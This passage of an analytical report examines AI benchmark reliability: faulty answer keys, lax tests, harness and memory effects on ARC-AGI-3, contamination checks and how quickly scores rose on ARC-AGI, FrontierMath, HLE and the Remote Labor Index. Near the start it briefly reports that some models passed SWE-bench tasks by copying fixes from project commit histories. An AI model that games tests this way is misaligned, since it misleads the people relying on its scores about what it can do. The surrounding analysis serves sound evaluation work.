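Some SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken in the opposite way, with tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. These tasks raise scores. In eight months, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests explain at most 69 of those. For the rest, the model must have guessed what the tests required or found it somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

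### Checks on the key

The most direct check is to have a second expert solve the question without seeing the key, as GPQA Diamond did with two specialists per question. Reading the official solution is a much weaker check, because a reviewer who knows the intended answer can easily miss that the question never asks for it. That may be how so many flawed tasks got past three engineers each in 2024. But independent solving costs far more, and hardly anyone may be qualified to solve the most specialized questions. Independent solving also misses errors that a whole field shares and ambiguities that both experts resolve the same way.

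A designer who can't audit every question can still audit a random sample, which gives an estimate of the overall error rate that an audit of failed questions alone can't. If 40 of 200 randomly chosen keys turn out to be wrong, the error rate is about 20%, with a standard error of about 3 points, and a model that answered every question correctly would score about 80%.

Models can help decide which questions experts should check. The designer runs several strong models a few times on each question and flags the questions where the models agree with each other but not with the key. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the statement of one public FrontierMath problem contained an error, and that several models had correctly answered the problem as written, with 281718171540. Models are very unlikely to give the same twelve-digit number by chance. Agreement is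 weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions, because three models that all miss the key on a five-option question will pick the same wrong option one time in 16 even if they choose at random.

This check works worst on the hardest questions, where models can't work out the answer and their attempts scatter whether the key is right or wrong. It can also flag a correct key when models share a misconception, so an expert has to make the final decision. It misses keys that wrongly give credit, because the models and the key agree on those questions. Someone has to examine a sample of the answers marked correct to find lax tests or mistakes that the models and the key share.

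Zhai and colleagues suggest using a model's stated confidence as another clue that a question is faulty. After they repaired faulty problem statements, average confidence on those questions rose by between 1.8 and 11.1 points, depending on the model. Shifts that small might help rank questions for review, but they could hardly show that a particular question is bad.

Errors will remain after release, so designers also need a way to receive corrections. Scale AI and its partners, for example, offered rewards for error reports on HLE. Public reporting brings in specialists the organizers would not have found. But people mostly notice errors that lower their own model's score and have little reason to report errors that raise it, so the corrections will tend to push scores up.

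Open correction also requires public questions, which can end up in training data. FrontierMath keeps nearly all of its problems private, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking them. It had been in use for about a year and a half before the June revision. One compromise is to keep the questions private and let independent experts audit a sample in confidence.

Whatever the method, each correction should produce a new version number, a list of changes and fresh scores for older models. Epoch AI's record for January 2026 includes two corrections to Tier 4 problems. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five OpenAI models gained credit. The other had an error in its statement, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI reran that problem only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved it. Each of the 48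 private problems is worth about two points, so a weaker model that could have solved the corrected version kept a score about two points too low.

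## Reading a near-zero score after release

A near-zero score may mean that a model lacks the ability the designers meant to test. It can also come from bad luck, screening, strict scoring, a loose comparison with people or a poor harness. Wrong answer keys explain little of the low score. Luck is the easiest to check because checking it requires no new test runs.

### No successes in n items

Suppose a model can solve a share p of all the questions that the designer might have written. The chance that it fails n independent questions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

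(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A model that solves 0 of 50 items could still have a true success rate of about 6%. A model with a true rate of 2% would score zero on such a test 36% of the time.

| Items, none solved | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% |

For 100 items, the bound is a little lower than the 3.7% from the Wilson interval, mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Claiming that a model solves fewer than 1% of such problems requires about 300 items and no successes.

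The bound also holds only if the items are independent. If 50 questions come in ten groups of five, and a model tends to get a whole group right or wrong together, the test is closer to ten items and the bound rises to about 26%. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game have the same problem, because a player has to finish each level to reach the next. The official scores come from 55 games, and a model that finishes none of them might still be able to finish one such game in 18.

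### Screening, repeated attempts and partial credit

If a model was used to screen the questions, the selection probably lowered its score and may make a later model look better by comparison. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% on HLE and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, with margins of error of 0.8 and 1.1 points. Sampling error can't explain that gain. But the older model was used to screen the questions, and the newer one came out after they were public, so the gain could reflect better ability, selection against the older model, or the newer model's exposure to the questions.

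The organizers write that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress", because models sometimes give a right answer that they can't repeat consistently. On a test with 2,500 questions, a rise from 3% to 5% can be statistically significant and still be poor evidence of progress.

Repeated attempts show whether a model never solves the items or solves them only rarely. Suppose a model that scored 0 of 50 gets 20 more attempts at each item. If it solves 15 of the items at least once, it scored zero partly because it is unreliable. If all 1,000 attempts fail, its average success rate on those 50 items is almost certainly below about 0.3%. But repeating the same items barely lowers the upper bound on its success rate across the wider pool of questions. A model that always solves 5% of the questions in the pool and never solves the others would score zero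 on 8% of random 50-item tests, however many times each test is repeated.

This check works only if the answers are hard to guess. With 20 attempts at a five-option question, a random guesser has a 99% chance of being right at least once.

Partial credit can show whether a model that fails under strict scoring was close to succeeding. On ARC-AGI-3, the natural measure is the number of levels completed, because the official score also depends on how few moves the model makes. OpenAI reports that on one public game, no leading model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, so using too many moves doesn't fully explain their low scores on that game.

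### The people in the comparison

ARC Prize tested people and models under different conditions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and played about nine games each. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30 minutes. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed with little effort, and it counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions.

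Some of these differences favour people. They saw a coloured picture, while the models received a text version of a grid with 4,096 cells. People also remembered what they had been thinking, and by the ninth game they had some practice with the format. Others favour the models, which had no time limit. Giving people the text grids and letting them keep only written notes between moves could measure the effect of the interface. If their scores dropped sharply, the interface would explain much of the gap.

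In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the claim that people score 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose a measure that would give this result. The user objects that the foundation bases the 100% mark on players who completed the level, doesn't report how the average person would score, and then penalizes any model that does worse. This is a fair objection to the 100%, but it doesn't explain why AI scores below 1%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the same rule. The best model at launch scored 0.50% on the private games. Those games are harder, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the added difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

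ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates that an average of 4.8 people solved each task in the semi-private set, out of nine or ten who tried, so the average tester solved at most 53% of the tasks they tried. A model that scored 60% would beat the average tester, even though each task had been solved by at least two people. The post adds that GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had already done better than the average tester.

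HLE has no comparable group, because each question came from a specialist who could answer it, but nobody could answer all 2,500. Phan and colleagues still describe the low scores as a "significant gap" between models and "the expert human frontier". They removed questions that models could answer but kept questions that nearly every expert would get wrong, so the size of that gap depends partly on how they selected the questions.

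### The harness on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize keeps the official harness for ARC-AGI-3 minimal because it wants to measure the model without the human ingenuity in the software around it. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize gives it no tools.

A Duke University team built a harness that let a model write Python code to search its own record of past moves. The team worked with three public games, and its system solved all three in about as many actions as people need. ARC Prize then ran the harness on the full public set, which the team had not seen. With the harness, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35.

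TR87 isn't among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the team's targets, although The Decoder describes the TR87 result as one on a known environment. By the paper's account, then, the harness seems to have worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Two games are weak evidence for or against the paper's conclusion that success on games a harness builder has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The TR87 result does support the paper's other conclusion, that the text format alone can't explain the zeros, since Opus 4.6 could play at least one such game almost perfectly in that format.

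Lost memory better explains part of the low scores. With OpenAI's two memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game in which no leading model had got past the first. It also wrote about a sixth as much text across the public games, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI notes that a low public score had surprised it before, and that the cause turned out to be a harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

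The GPT-6 Astra results show the same effect on the semi-private games. The widely quoted pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different settings of reasoning effort. ARC Prize published scores for all six settings, which allow a closer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
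| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness matters most at low effort, where switching harnesses raises the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Oddly, Astra does better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes its plan in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. A model with private reasoning loses most of that reasoning after each move. The memory features also reduced the cost of the runs at every setting, from $26,098 to $17,332 at maximum effort.

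The Next Web also mentions that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it. The two results are only loosely comparable because the official score also depends on the number of moves.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and reports their results separately. A reader who wants to know whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game should give more weight to the one with memory features, because these are general-purpose settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. They also contain no strategy for these games. By contrast, the builders of the Duke harness had access to three of the games while designing it.

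The line between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique from outside researchers and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If retained memory also becomes part of the models, the distinction between the two scores will matter less.

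A useful way to investigate a near-zero score is to retest the same model and change only the memory. Doing this with Opus 4.6 would show how much its low score at launch (0.50%) was due to limited ability and how much to limited memory.

### ARC Prize's case for a missing ability

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does. It argues that models with low scores must lack some of the abilities people use to learn new things, such as exploring, inferring the rules, setting a goal and planning. Its reasoning is that untrained people can work out the games on first contact, and the games need no language or specialist knowledge, so a model can't fail for lack of facts. In its post on the human tests, the foundation presents the dataset as proof that we do not yet have AGI.

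The human data support the first step but can't alone show why models fail. The harness experiments show that models failed partly because they lacked memory, which a tester can restore with two settings. An earlier contest also weakens the argument. In the summer of 2025, a small neural network scored 12.58% on three hidden preview games through informed trial and error, by learning which actions would change the picture. The final private games are different, so 12.58% isn't comparable with 0.50%, but the result shows that a program with no claim to general intelligence could make progress on games of this type.

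OpenAI also objected in its July post that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. A model that can do that seems unlikely to be hopeless at 2D puzzles. But these examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides, Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, and both games explain their rules in words. ARC Prize designed its games to remove that kind of help.

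Astra's results are the strongest challenge to ARC Prize's interpretation. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more moves than people even after they learned to win. That specific prediction about what models lacked proved wrong within six months, and ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

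The foundation's staff still don't call the model AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That parity depends on the harness with memory, a condition missing from the quotation in OpenAI's post. Kamradt's colleague Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it had said in advance that a top score wouldn't prove AGI.

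That is consistent, because failing a test that any general learner should pass can show that a system isn't a general learner, even though passing it wouldn't prove that the system is one. The launch scores were good evidence that the models, as tested, couldn't learn these games, but they didn't establish that what the models lacked was as broad as general intelligence, or that it would take long to add.

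### Bowman's argument against general conclusions

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers who want to avoid hype often describe language models as less capable than they are. One of his examples is adversarially collected tests. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score zero on a test made up only of its mistakes, and models similar enough to it will also do badly, whatever their ability. Even a careful person could score zero, because people often disagree about the right label and a designer could collect only the items on which that person was in the minority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

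He found papers that ignored this. Talmor and colleagues, for instance, cited results on Adversarial NLI as showing that language models don't account for negation. The results can't support such a general claim, because the people who wrote the test were looking for examples the model got wrong.

His second warning is against treating old results as evidence about newer models. In 2017, researchers added distracting sentences to SQuAD, a reading test, and the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on one version. Other papers kept citing this as a weakness of language models in general, though by 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same version. Similarly, BERT did slightly worse than chance on a small set of pronoun puzzles. BERT's score was far below the limit for that kind of model, since DeBERTa, a later model of broadly the same kind, reached 96%.

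Bowman thinks such mistakes do harm beyond the research field. Companies that see a system working will stop listening to critics who insist it can't, including when the critics are right about its dangers. Governments and researchers will prepare badly for more capable systems if they underestimate current ones. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test's designers set out to trick that model or one like it.

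GPT-4o's 2.7% on HLE is weak evidence of what AI models could do at the time, because GPT-4o lacked extended reasoning, was already well behind o1, and had helped to screen the questions. Opus 4.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence. Opus was among the strongest models in March 2026, and the paper describes no step that removed games because a language model beat them. Still, ARC Prize looks for kinds of task that are easy for people and hard for AI. This is also a form of selection, applied once to the whole benchmark instead of item by item, so a low score is weak evidence about how models compare with people in general.

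Calling a near-zero score "meaningless" is too strong when an adversarial test's designers also publish scores on an unscreened sample. Bowman himself treats comparisons between models as a largely separate question from absolute scores.

HLE's organizers accept part of his case, acknowledging that the screen lowered the scores. They also didn't expect the scores to stay low. In their 2025 preprint, they considered it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but that forecast isn't in the 2026 version in *Nature*. In both versions, they say that a high score wouldn't by itself indicate AGI or the ability to do independent research.

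### What a later rise can mean

A score may rise from near zero because the model became more capable, the harness improved, or the developer trained on the public items or close imitations of them. Comparisons that change one factor at a time can separate some of these causes.

Astra's two scores at maximum effort, 62.7% and 98.6%, come from the same model on the same games, so training can't explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% both come from the Standard harness, which leaves greater ability, more relevant training, or both to explain that rise. Nobody can divide the whole rise into fixed shares for the model and the harness. Retained memory added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 36 to Astra's on the semi-private ones, and it may have added nothing to the score of a model too weak to use what it remembered.

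Picking the best of several runs can also raise a score. The Next Web reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to describe a company re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves. If six equally good runs each have a standard error of 2 points, the best will be about 2.5 points too high on average. That difference hardly matters at 60%, but it could more than double a score of 2%.

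Scores on public test items can rise without any gain in ability. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a program that gets 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human moves. For this reason, ARC Prize never includes scores from those games on its official leaderboard.

Training on imitations is harder to detect. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. Models receive the tasks as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's codes for green (3) and magenta (6) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC-AGI.

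This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC material. It doesn't show how much that material raised the score, since a model could learn the colour codes from a few web pages.

### Private sets and fresh items

A private set like HLE's can reveal whether a model was trained on the public questions, if the designer draws both sets from the same pool. Suppose a new model scores 40% on HLE's 2,500 public questions and 30% on 500 private ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. HLE's organizers also list models separately if they were released after the questions became public.

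Scores on the public and private ARC-AGI-3 sets can't be compared so simply, because the foundation deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but the gap may be due entirely to difficulty. An older model's scores can help estimate how much of a gap to expect from difficulty alone. Suppose a model trained before the release scores 20% on the public set and 15% on the private one, while a newer model scores 60% and 40%. The older model's odds of success are about 30% lower on the private set. Applying the same reduction to the newer model's odds gives an expected private score of 51%. Its actual score is 11 points lower, which would be a reason to suspect training on the public items. This method doesn't work when scores are near zero, because the older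 model's odds are too uncertain.

Making the private games different does protect against developers training on imitations of the public ones. If the two sets closely resembled each other, training on enough imitations could raise scores on both, and comparing the scores would not reveal the problem. The foundation has two private sets of 55 games each. It uses one, the semi-private set, to test models through companies' own servers, which carries a small risk that the games leak, and reserves the other for its competition.

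Astra's scores come from the semi-private set, so replaying public solutions can't explain them. Training on many invented games of the same type still could, at least in part. If the model had become better at learning in general, it should also have improved on unrelated tests. The Next Web reported that, at launch, Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. It gained on some of the component tests and lost ground on others. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets, so the old version may have been poor at separating the strongest models.

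The most direct test is for the designer to write new items by the original procedure after the newer model's training has ended, then score an older model and the newer one on both the old and the new items. The older model is needed because a new set can be harder by accident, as ImageNet-v2 was. If both models do worse on the new items by a similar amount, the new items are harder. If only the newer model does worse, it had probably learned the old ones.

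## How fast scores rose on successive benchmarks

Well before ChatGPT, models were already doing well on new benchmarks within months. In August 2018, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues released SWAG, a test of common sense in which a model reads about a scene and picks the most likely of four continuations. A program wrote the wrong continuations, and the researchers kept those that their classifiers had trouble distinguishing from the real one. The best model scored 59%, compared with 88% for people. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86%.

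The researchers concluded that BERT had largely learned to spot the style of machine-written endings. In 2019 they released HellaSwag, using a better text generator and BERT as the filter. BERT's score fell to 47%, while people scored above 95%. From the trend in existing models, they estimated that reaching human level would take a billion GPU hours unless algorithms improved. Algorithms improved, and OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly four years after HellaSwag's release.

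Guessing earns 25% on both tests, so neither began at its floor. Later benchmarks started much lower.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how much it already knows. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. Search programs did better over the same period.

Scores on the ARC tasks then rose sharply. In November 2024, entrants in ARC Prize's contest passed 50% on the private tasks. In December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a different hidden set, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the preview partly on public ARC tasks. The o3 it released the next spring was a different model and scored 53.0% at the setting tested, so a chart that treats the two as one model wrongly shows a decline. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached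 98% in early 2026.

When ARC Prize announced the o3 preview's score, it also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and o3 scored 3.0%, though with far less computing than the forecast allowed for. The forecast for people looks doubtful because the average tester solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks they tried, although a "smart person" may do better than the average tester. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 50% in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% two months later.

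Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. The best score on the official harness went from 0.50% at release in March 2026 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The time from release to 50% was about 60 months for ARC-AGI-1, nine for ARC-AGI-2 and five for ARC-AGI-3. Some of that drop surely reflects faster progress, but for most of ARC-AGI-1's 60 months no model could reason at length, while models that could already existed when its successors came out. The three tests also score different things, since only ARC-AGI-3 penalizes wasted moves. Three such points are too few and too different to predict how long a fourth version will last.

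### FrontierMath and its fourth tier

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to measure how close models come to doing research mathematics. No model solved more than 2% of the problems at launch in November 2024. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist whom Epoch AI consulted, expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought getting even one right was well beyond AI systems at the time.

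Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10%. The model version, the computing budget and the set of problems had all changed between the two results. OpenAI also had an interest in the higher score, since it had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Even 10% was at least five times the record at launch, five months earlier.

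Epoch AI then added Tier 4, its hardest problems, and suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of the 50 problems. The AI co-mathematician system later scored 48% on the non-public problems in the original set. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 faulty problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

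Progress expected to take "decades" took 14 months. The correction made the final score possible, because if all 19 faulty problems had unusable answer keys, a perfect solver would have scored only about 62% on the original set. But the correction can't explain the rise from 5% to 48%, which happened before any large revision.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on HLE rose more gradually. In their January 2025 preprint, Phan and colleagues described it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, calls it only an "expert-level" benchmark, a claim that is easier to defend.

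The preprint gives o1 a score of 9.1% on 3,000 questions. The final set has 2,500 questions, some from a backup pool, and a different model grades the answers. The same GPT-4o model scored 3.3% in the preprint and 2.7% on the final set, so a half-point rise between the two versions would not show that a model had improved.

By April 2025, the best score on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* leaderboard was 18.6%. Scale AI's main leaderboard also includes questions with images. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led it with 46.4% on 1 May 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. By late November, the top score had reached 54.8%, more than eight points above the next model's.

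Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives a similar result from a separate test. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, led with 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions. Claude Opus 5 was second with 54.9%, a difference too small to show which model is better.

The preprint forecast that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but it didn't specify whether they could use tools. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% on the text-only questions for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model at once and can use tools, including web search. If tools count, the forecast came true five months early. Without tools, progress was slower than forecast. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 40.4% on the text-only questions when Zhai and colleagues tested it, and the two leaderboards suggest that models passed 50% between May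 and August 2026, four to eight months late.

New versions will soon make the series harder to follow. In September 2026, the organizers updated HLE-Rolling, a separate edition in which they correct errors. According to an update note on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so the same model's score could move in either direction. The organizers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2%. Much of the 25-point gap between that score and the 54.8% may come from the choice of questions.

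### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can do freelance work that a client would accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Its 240 projects come from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork and include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The designers started with 550 projects and, regardless of what models could do, kept those where the human work was complete, reproducible and of professional quality.

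The automation rate is the share of projects in which reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. At launch the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Common faults included amateurish quality, missing or cut-off files, and buildings that changed shape between drawings.

The rate barely moved for months. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, or ten projects, but a gain of four projects is only about one standard error. Scale Labs also ranks agents by asking reviewers which of two deliverables is better. Newer models consistently beat older ones on that measure, which suggests that the work was improving even though most of it still wasn't good enough for a client to pay for.

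Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported a jump to 16.1% in July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the same figure for Claude Fable 5, based on 218 projects at that point. With all 240 counted, the rate is 15.8%, or 38 projects. That is well above the launch score, even allowing for sampling error.

How much of the gain belongs to the model is less clear. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup than the one used at launch:

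| | At launch | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | OpenHands or a computer-use environment | Claude Code or Codex with computer use |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before submission | None described | A second agent criticizes the work and the first revises it |

Each agent also had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Fable 5 had a higher budget because it costs more per word, so the extra money did not buy it three times as much work. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the same software and critic, which suggests that the step from 8.3% to 15.8% is mostly due to the model. The step from 4.2% to 8.3% could be due to either the model or the new setup, and running Opus 4.6 again in that setup would help show which.

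A change of grader would have distorted the series far more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate on four older agents matched that of human reviewers, about 3%. The judge was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file. If the organizers had switched to the automated judge in 2026, the chart would have shown a surge caused largely by grading error. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

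Scores have risen more slowly on RLI than on the other recent benchmarks, but the gap is smaller than RLI's first months suggested. The RLI score was 15.8% eight months after release, whereas the ARC-AGI-2 score passed 50% in nine months.

### The series side by side

| Benchmark | First score | Passed 50% | Months to 50% | Later score | What changed along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | November 2024 | 60 | 98% (early 2026) | Hidden sets differ between contest and commercial models |
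| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, spring 2025) | December 2025 | 9 | 84.6% (February 2026) | Computing per task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | September 2026 | 5 | 62.7% (September 2026) | Human baseline revised in April; the 99.9% comes from another harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | By September 2026 | 14 at most | 97.6% (September 2026) | Problems corrected and removed in June 2026 |
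| HLE, without tools | 9.1% (January 2025) | May to August 2026 | 15 to 19 | 54.8% (November 2026) | Question set and grader changed in 2025; the August figure is text-only and from Artificial Analysis |
| RLI | 2.5% (October 2025) | Not by July 2026 | More than 8 | 15.8% (July 2026) | Agent software, budgets and critic |

The months are counted from each benchmark's release, so they depend partly on how difficult the designer made the benchmark for the models of the time. They also depend on how varied the items are. If all the items need the same few abilities, a model that acquires those abilities can solve most of them at once. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, all share a format and reward a player who remembers what it has tried. HLE covers more than a hundred subjects and RLI covers 23 kinds of freelance work, so an improvement in algebra or video editing helps with only some of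 the items.

Variety is probably only part of the explanation, because RLI also requires agents to operate professional software and satisfy a client on every important point. The length of the work seems to matter less than one would expect, and the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

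### Why forecasts from the floor go wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the hardest problems in a competitive programming test. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026. Models have already reached 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. One set may not settle the question, but the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

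The shape of the scale makes such errors easy. Under the item response formula, with equally difficult items, a model that improves by equal steps of ability might score 2%, then 14%, then 57%, then 91%. Suppose each step takes six months. A forecaster who underestimates progress by six months might predict 14% when the model will score 57%, an error of 43 points. One step earlier, the same six-month error would have been only 12 points. Forecasts of the date on which a model will pass a given score avoid part of this problem, since the error is six months in both cases.

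People also based their predictions on the wrong things. Mathematicians judged FrontierMath by how hard its problems are for people. HellaSwag's designers said their estimate held algorithms fixed, but algorithms then changed.

"Humanity's Last Exam" (Phan et al.) correctly predicted that scores on its benchmark, HLE, would rise quickly, but it overstated the precedents. It said that benchmarks had recently gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time, citing GPQA and ARC-AGI. GPQA Diamond had started at 39%, well above chance, and ARC-AGI-1 had taken five years, with scores flat for most of that time. Both were also famous for models' success on them, and relying on such cases is a common problem with this kind of evidence.

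### Designers publish the tests that models fail

A researcher has little to publish if current models already score 95% on a new test, so most such tests presumably never appear. In 2026, one author released a benchmark of 17 questions about the *Wings of Fire* novels as a joke and retired it in the same post. The leading models had answered nearly every question correctly on the first day.

As a result, new benchmarks start with low scores every year, however capable models have become. In the autumn of 2026, when models had nearly finished FrontierMath Tier 4, SemiAnalysis released GDPx with a best score of 12%. Around the same time, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. These results are informative about the particular tasks, but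 a steady supply of low first scores is not evidence that progress has stalled, because designers would keep looking for failures until none were left.

The same selection exaggerates the later rise. Designers choose tests that current models do badly on, and some of the low scores come from an unsuitable harness or from limits that developers are about to remove. Those scores would rise even if models improved no faster than before. To estimate the general pace of progress, an analyst would also need the tests that designers abandoned because models were already good at them. Scores on those tests have less room to rise, so their average gain over the next year would be smaller.

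### Writers follow the tests that became famous

Articles about rapid saturation draw their examples from the benchmarks that saturated rapidly, because a rise from 1% to 90% in a year makes a good story. A benchmark where scores rise only from 1% to 4% gets little attention, and people stop running new models on it.

Suppose designers release five benchmarks on the same day, and models eventually take 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 months to pass 50% on them. A writer looking back after 24 months would find that models had passed 50% on three of them, in an average of 14 months. The average for all five is about 32 months, but the writer can't include the two slower benchmarks because models haven't reached 50% on them yet.

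Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored. They are common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The usual method is to record them as "more than 24 months" instead of dropping them. In this example, that is enough to find the median, 24 months, because three of the five have passed by then. It isn't enough to calculate the average, but it prevents the most misleading summary. For this reason, RLI belongs in the comparison, entered as "more than 8".

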